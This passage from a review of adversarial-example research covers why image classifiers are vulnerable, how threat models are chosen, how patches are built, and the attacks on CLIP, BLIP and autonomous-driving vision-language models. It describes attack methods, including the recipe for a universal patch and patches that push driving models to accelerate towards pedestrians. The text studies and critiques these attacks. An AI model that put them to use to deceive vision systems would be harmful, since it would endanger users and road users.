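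Ilyas and colleagues make the same connection for two classes that follow Gaussian distributions. The best classifier measures distance relative to how much the data vary in each direction, so a small step in a direction with little variation can count as a large change. An ℓ2 limit on the attacker treats distance the same way in every direction. The classifier is vulnerable in directions where the two measures differ, and a useful feature in those directions is not robust.

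The two accounts mostly explain different things. The boundary account describes how far an image must move to cross a decision boundary and which directions take many images across it. The feature account explains why training makes a network sensitive to those directions. Zhang and colleagues stress that their explanation does not rely on curvature, but it is compatible with the measurements of curved boundaries, because the strongly curved directions that Jetley and colleagues found also acted as features of a class.

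Neither boundary geometry nor useful features can fully explain adversarial perturbations. Training on mislabelled perturbed images produced accurate networks, which would not have happened if vulnerable directions were only accidents of a boundary's shape. But the new networks learned much less from universal perturbations than they would have if every perturbation consisted of features that generalise well. Useful features therefore explain perturbations for single images better than universal ones, which leaves more for boundary geometry to explain in the universal case.

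The transfer results are also evidence against a simple version of the feature account. Zhang and colleagues computed "sea lion" perturbations on five ImageNet networks and tested each one on the others. Between networks of different families, the perturbations fooled the second network on 35% to 60% of images but produced the label "sea lion" on less than 2%. A perturbation built from features that all networks use to recognise sea lions should have produced that label far more often. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs, the perturbations produced the label on 14% of images in one direction and 45% in the other. Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations produced their target label on a second network less often than single-image perturbations did.

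A newer explanation looks at how networks store features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. It does this by storing them as directions that are not perpendicular to one another, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

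aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

A feature's reading is its own activation plus interference from the other features. Suppose a layer stores five features in two dimensions, as arrows 72 degrees apart. An image has activation 1 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second. The readings are 1.28 and 1.21, so the image gets the first feature's label. An attacker then adds an activation of 0.1 for the third feature. Its arrow points mostly away from the first and partly towards the second, so the readings become 1.20 and 1.24 and the label changes. The new label is wrong because the first feature still has the largest activation.

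Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on an artificial task of this kind, in which they could calculate the most effective perturbation exactly. Perturbations from PGD matched it closely, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When they made the networks' feature arrangements more alike, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output.

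The title of another paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), presents superposition as a rival to the feature account. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements explanations based on data and decision boundaries. Superposition may help explain the sea lion results, because networks that learn the same features can still arrange them differently, but nobody has tested this on those perturbations.

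### What an attacker may change

Papernot and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner, had already published attacks that limit the number of changed inputs (ℓ0 attacks) in 2016. The one-pixel attack's influence is clearer in later arguments about how to test a defence. Kotyan and Vargas, the latter a co-author of the one-pixel paper, argued in 2019 that a robustness test needs both an ℓ0 and an ℓ∞ attack.

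One attack limited the number of changed pixels (ℓ0), and the other limited the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞). Both used evolutionary search, so the same test works on any network that returns class probabilities. A network's robustness could differ greatly between the two attacks, so a ranking of networks or defences under one norm did not hold under the other. The ℓ∞ attack needed only about 12% as much perturbation as the one-pixel attack to achieve similar results.

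A limit on the number of changed pixels and a limit on the change to each value allow largely different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes at most 20 pixels can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1,975, and one that changes each value by at most 8 levels can have a length of up to 443. A perturbation within both limits can have a length of at most 62. A defence that works within one limit may therefore have been tested on very few of the perturbations the other allows, and ℓ∞ training gave little protection against 20-pixel attacks.

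Even together, the two tests leave out many changes that a person would hardly mind, such as a small rotation or a tighter crop. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected more broadly that real attackers rarely need to keep their changes tiny. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can alter it visibly, as long as it still gives viewers what they want. An attacker may also try ordinary images until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers to state who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and which inputs are possible.

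By this standard, the one-pixel attack is hard to justify as a security threat, because an attacker who can edit one pixel of a stored image can almost always edit more. Universal perturbations are easier to justify, since an attacker may have to prepare a change before seeing the image. But that attacker wouldn't have to keep the change within 10 levels.

One reply is that tests with small perturbations have purposes other than security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues also list measuring a system's worst-case behavior and comparing machine perception with human perception. The one-pixel attack serves both purposes well, since changing one pixel would seldom change what a person sees in a photograph. Goodfellow was an author of both papers, so the two positions are less opposed than they may seem.

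Park and colleagues defend norm limits as an effective benchmark and add that robustness within them agrees to some degree with human vision. Ilyas and colleagues give a related reason for training against small perturbations, which is that it changes the features a network relies on. Both replies defend the scientific value of the tests, but Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticised their use as evidence about security. Neither reply shows that a network with high robust accuracy is safe from an attacker who ignores the limit.

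This debate was about small perturbations in general, and neither attack caused it, but both are useful examples. The one-pixel attack has a clear limit on how much of the image can change, but no plausible attacker. A real attacker could plausibly use a universal perturbation, although the limit on its size is arbitrary.

### Adversarial patches

In December 2017, Brown and colleagues published *Adversarial Patch*, which drops the requirement that a change be small. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that makes a classifier return a chosen label for any scene containing it. Like a few-pixel attack, it can change pixels to any colour and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It also works on images the attacker has not seen, as a universal perturbation does.

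Brown and colleagues computed a patch by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a random photograph.
2. Paste the patch into it at a random position, size and angle.
3. Compute the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the patch.
4. Change the patch to raise that probability.

Training over random changes of view, known as expectation over transformation, favours patterns that still work when a camera sees them from a new angle or distance. A patch covering 5% of a 224 × 224 image takes up about 2,500 pixels, while 50 scattered pixels usually suffice against an ordinary network. But an attacker can print a solid patch and put it on a table, which is impossible with 50 separate pixels that must appear at exact positions in the final image.

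Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana on it, and VGG-16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the same network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had used VGG-16, among other networks, to make the patch, so the demonstration shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it works on an unknown network.

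Brown and colleagues suggested that patches exploit the way researchers train image classifiers. A photograph may contain several objects, but its label names only one, so the network has to pick the most prominent. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. Zhang and colleagues later found something similar for faint universal perturbations, whose scores dominated those of the image. Park and colleagues found that small squares of a universal perturbation can work alone and that the whole pattern still works when shifted, which also makes patches and universal perturbations look closely related.

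The similarity between the one-pixel and patch attacks doesn't show that one led to the other. The one-pixel paper appeared only two months before the patch paper, and others had already published local physical attacks. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with printed spectacle frames. In mid-2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier misread it in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Those stickers were designed for one kind of sign, whereas a patch is meant to work in any scene. Attacks that work across images were already familiar from universal perturbations, published a year before the patch paper, but the patch paper took expectation over transformation from separate work on physical objects.

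Patches also address part of Gilmer and colleagues' objection. The attacker can be a person with a printer, who can make any change that fits on the printed surface but must prepare the pattern before the camera takes a picture. However, physical tests usually involve only a few objects, cameras and networks, so they cover a small part of the conditions in which someone might use a patch.

### Models that combine images and text

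Many newer systems, including the well-known CLIP, connect an image network to a text network. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, and its training moves the vectors of matching pairs close together. It can then classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Larger systems often reuse CLIP's image network to answer questions about pictures, so a perturbation that disrupts this network can affect many products.

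In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang and colleagues (2025) compute a universal perturbation for an attacker who does not know the target model. The attacker can develop it on many other models, but using all of them at every step would be slow. X-Transfer therefore selects a few at each step from a large collection of CLIP-type networks, favouring those that seem most useful for the search. Huang and colleagues report that a single perturbation can work across images, datasets, networks and tasks, including on larger models that contain a CLIP-type image network.

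X-Transfer builds directly on the original universal perturbations, which transferred between ImageNet networks, but it claims transfer between models with different tasks and outputs as well. However, many of the networks it attacks share a training method, or even an image network, with those used to develop its perturbations. Its success on them is therefore weaker evidence that it would work on a system built on a different kind of vision network.

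*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacks BLIP, a model that captions images. BLIP divides an image of 384 by 384 pixels into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack is a universal version of Patch-Fool, an earlier method for single images. It finds the blocks where the network's attention weights are highest in a small batch of photographs, selects those that appear most often across the batch, and uses gradients to recolour them so that BLIP's caption moves towards "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. It then applies the same colours to the same block positions in every new image.

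Parekh used 20 photographs to compute each attack and tested it on 50 others from a different collection. With seven blocks, covering about 1.2% of the image, the reported success rates were 94% for harmless words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for offensive slang. The results for individual words average 94%, 93% and 95%, close to the reported rates. With three blocks, however, the individual results average 34% to 46%, well below the 46% to 61% that the paper reports.

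The published examples suggest that the attack reliably inserts a chosen word but does not control the whole caption, although Parekh describes it as producing arbitrary captions. When the chosen word was "bottle", BLIP wrote "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". Inserting one word could still cause harm, for instance by putting an insult in a photo description for a blind user. Parekh had full access to BLIP's weights and did not test whether the blocks work on any other model.

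In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial patches transfer between three models that describe a road scene and recommend an action. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they placed patches on a bus shelter near a crossing and on a billboard beside a motorway. The crossing patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian was in the road, and the motorway patch was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a barrier.

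The search used only the models' outputs and took about 6,000 queries per patch. Each trial was a recorded approach to the patch, from which the researchers took 8 to 12 frames. The table gives their success rates at the crossing:

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
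| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the motorway, patches succeeded 74% to 86% of the time on the model they were made for and 62% to 74% of the time on the other models. The transfer rates are much higher than those for "sea lion" perturbations, which also targeted a specific output. But a driving model chooses among only a few actions, so an attack is far more likely to produce the intended output by chance than on an ImageNet network with 1,000 labels.

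The paper's headline transfer rates of 73% to 91% are less reliable than these raw figures. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original. By that definition, the LeapVAD patch has a transfer rate of 101% on OmniDrive at the crossing, but the paper gives 85%, the figure you get by dividing by OmniDrive's own rate instead.

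The experiment was also small: each figure in the table is based on 40 to 60 recommendations, from five trials of 8 to 12 frames. A rate of 65% could be off by about 13 percentage points even if the frames were independent, and successive frames from the same approach are not. Most of the differences between the three models are therefore too small to rank them.

The most important missing number is how often the models recommended the unsafe action with no patch in view, which Fernandez and colleagues planned to measure but do not report. A patch optimised on all three models at once succeeded 64% to 70% of the time, about as often as patches made for a different model. This could mean that the models share a weakness or that they often give bad advice near any striking picture. Repeating the trials with an ordinary advertisement on the same billboard would help distinguish these explanations.
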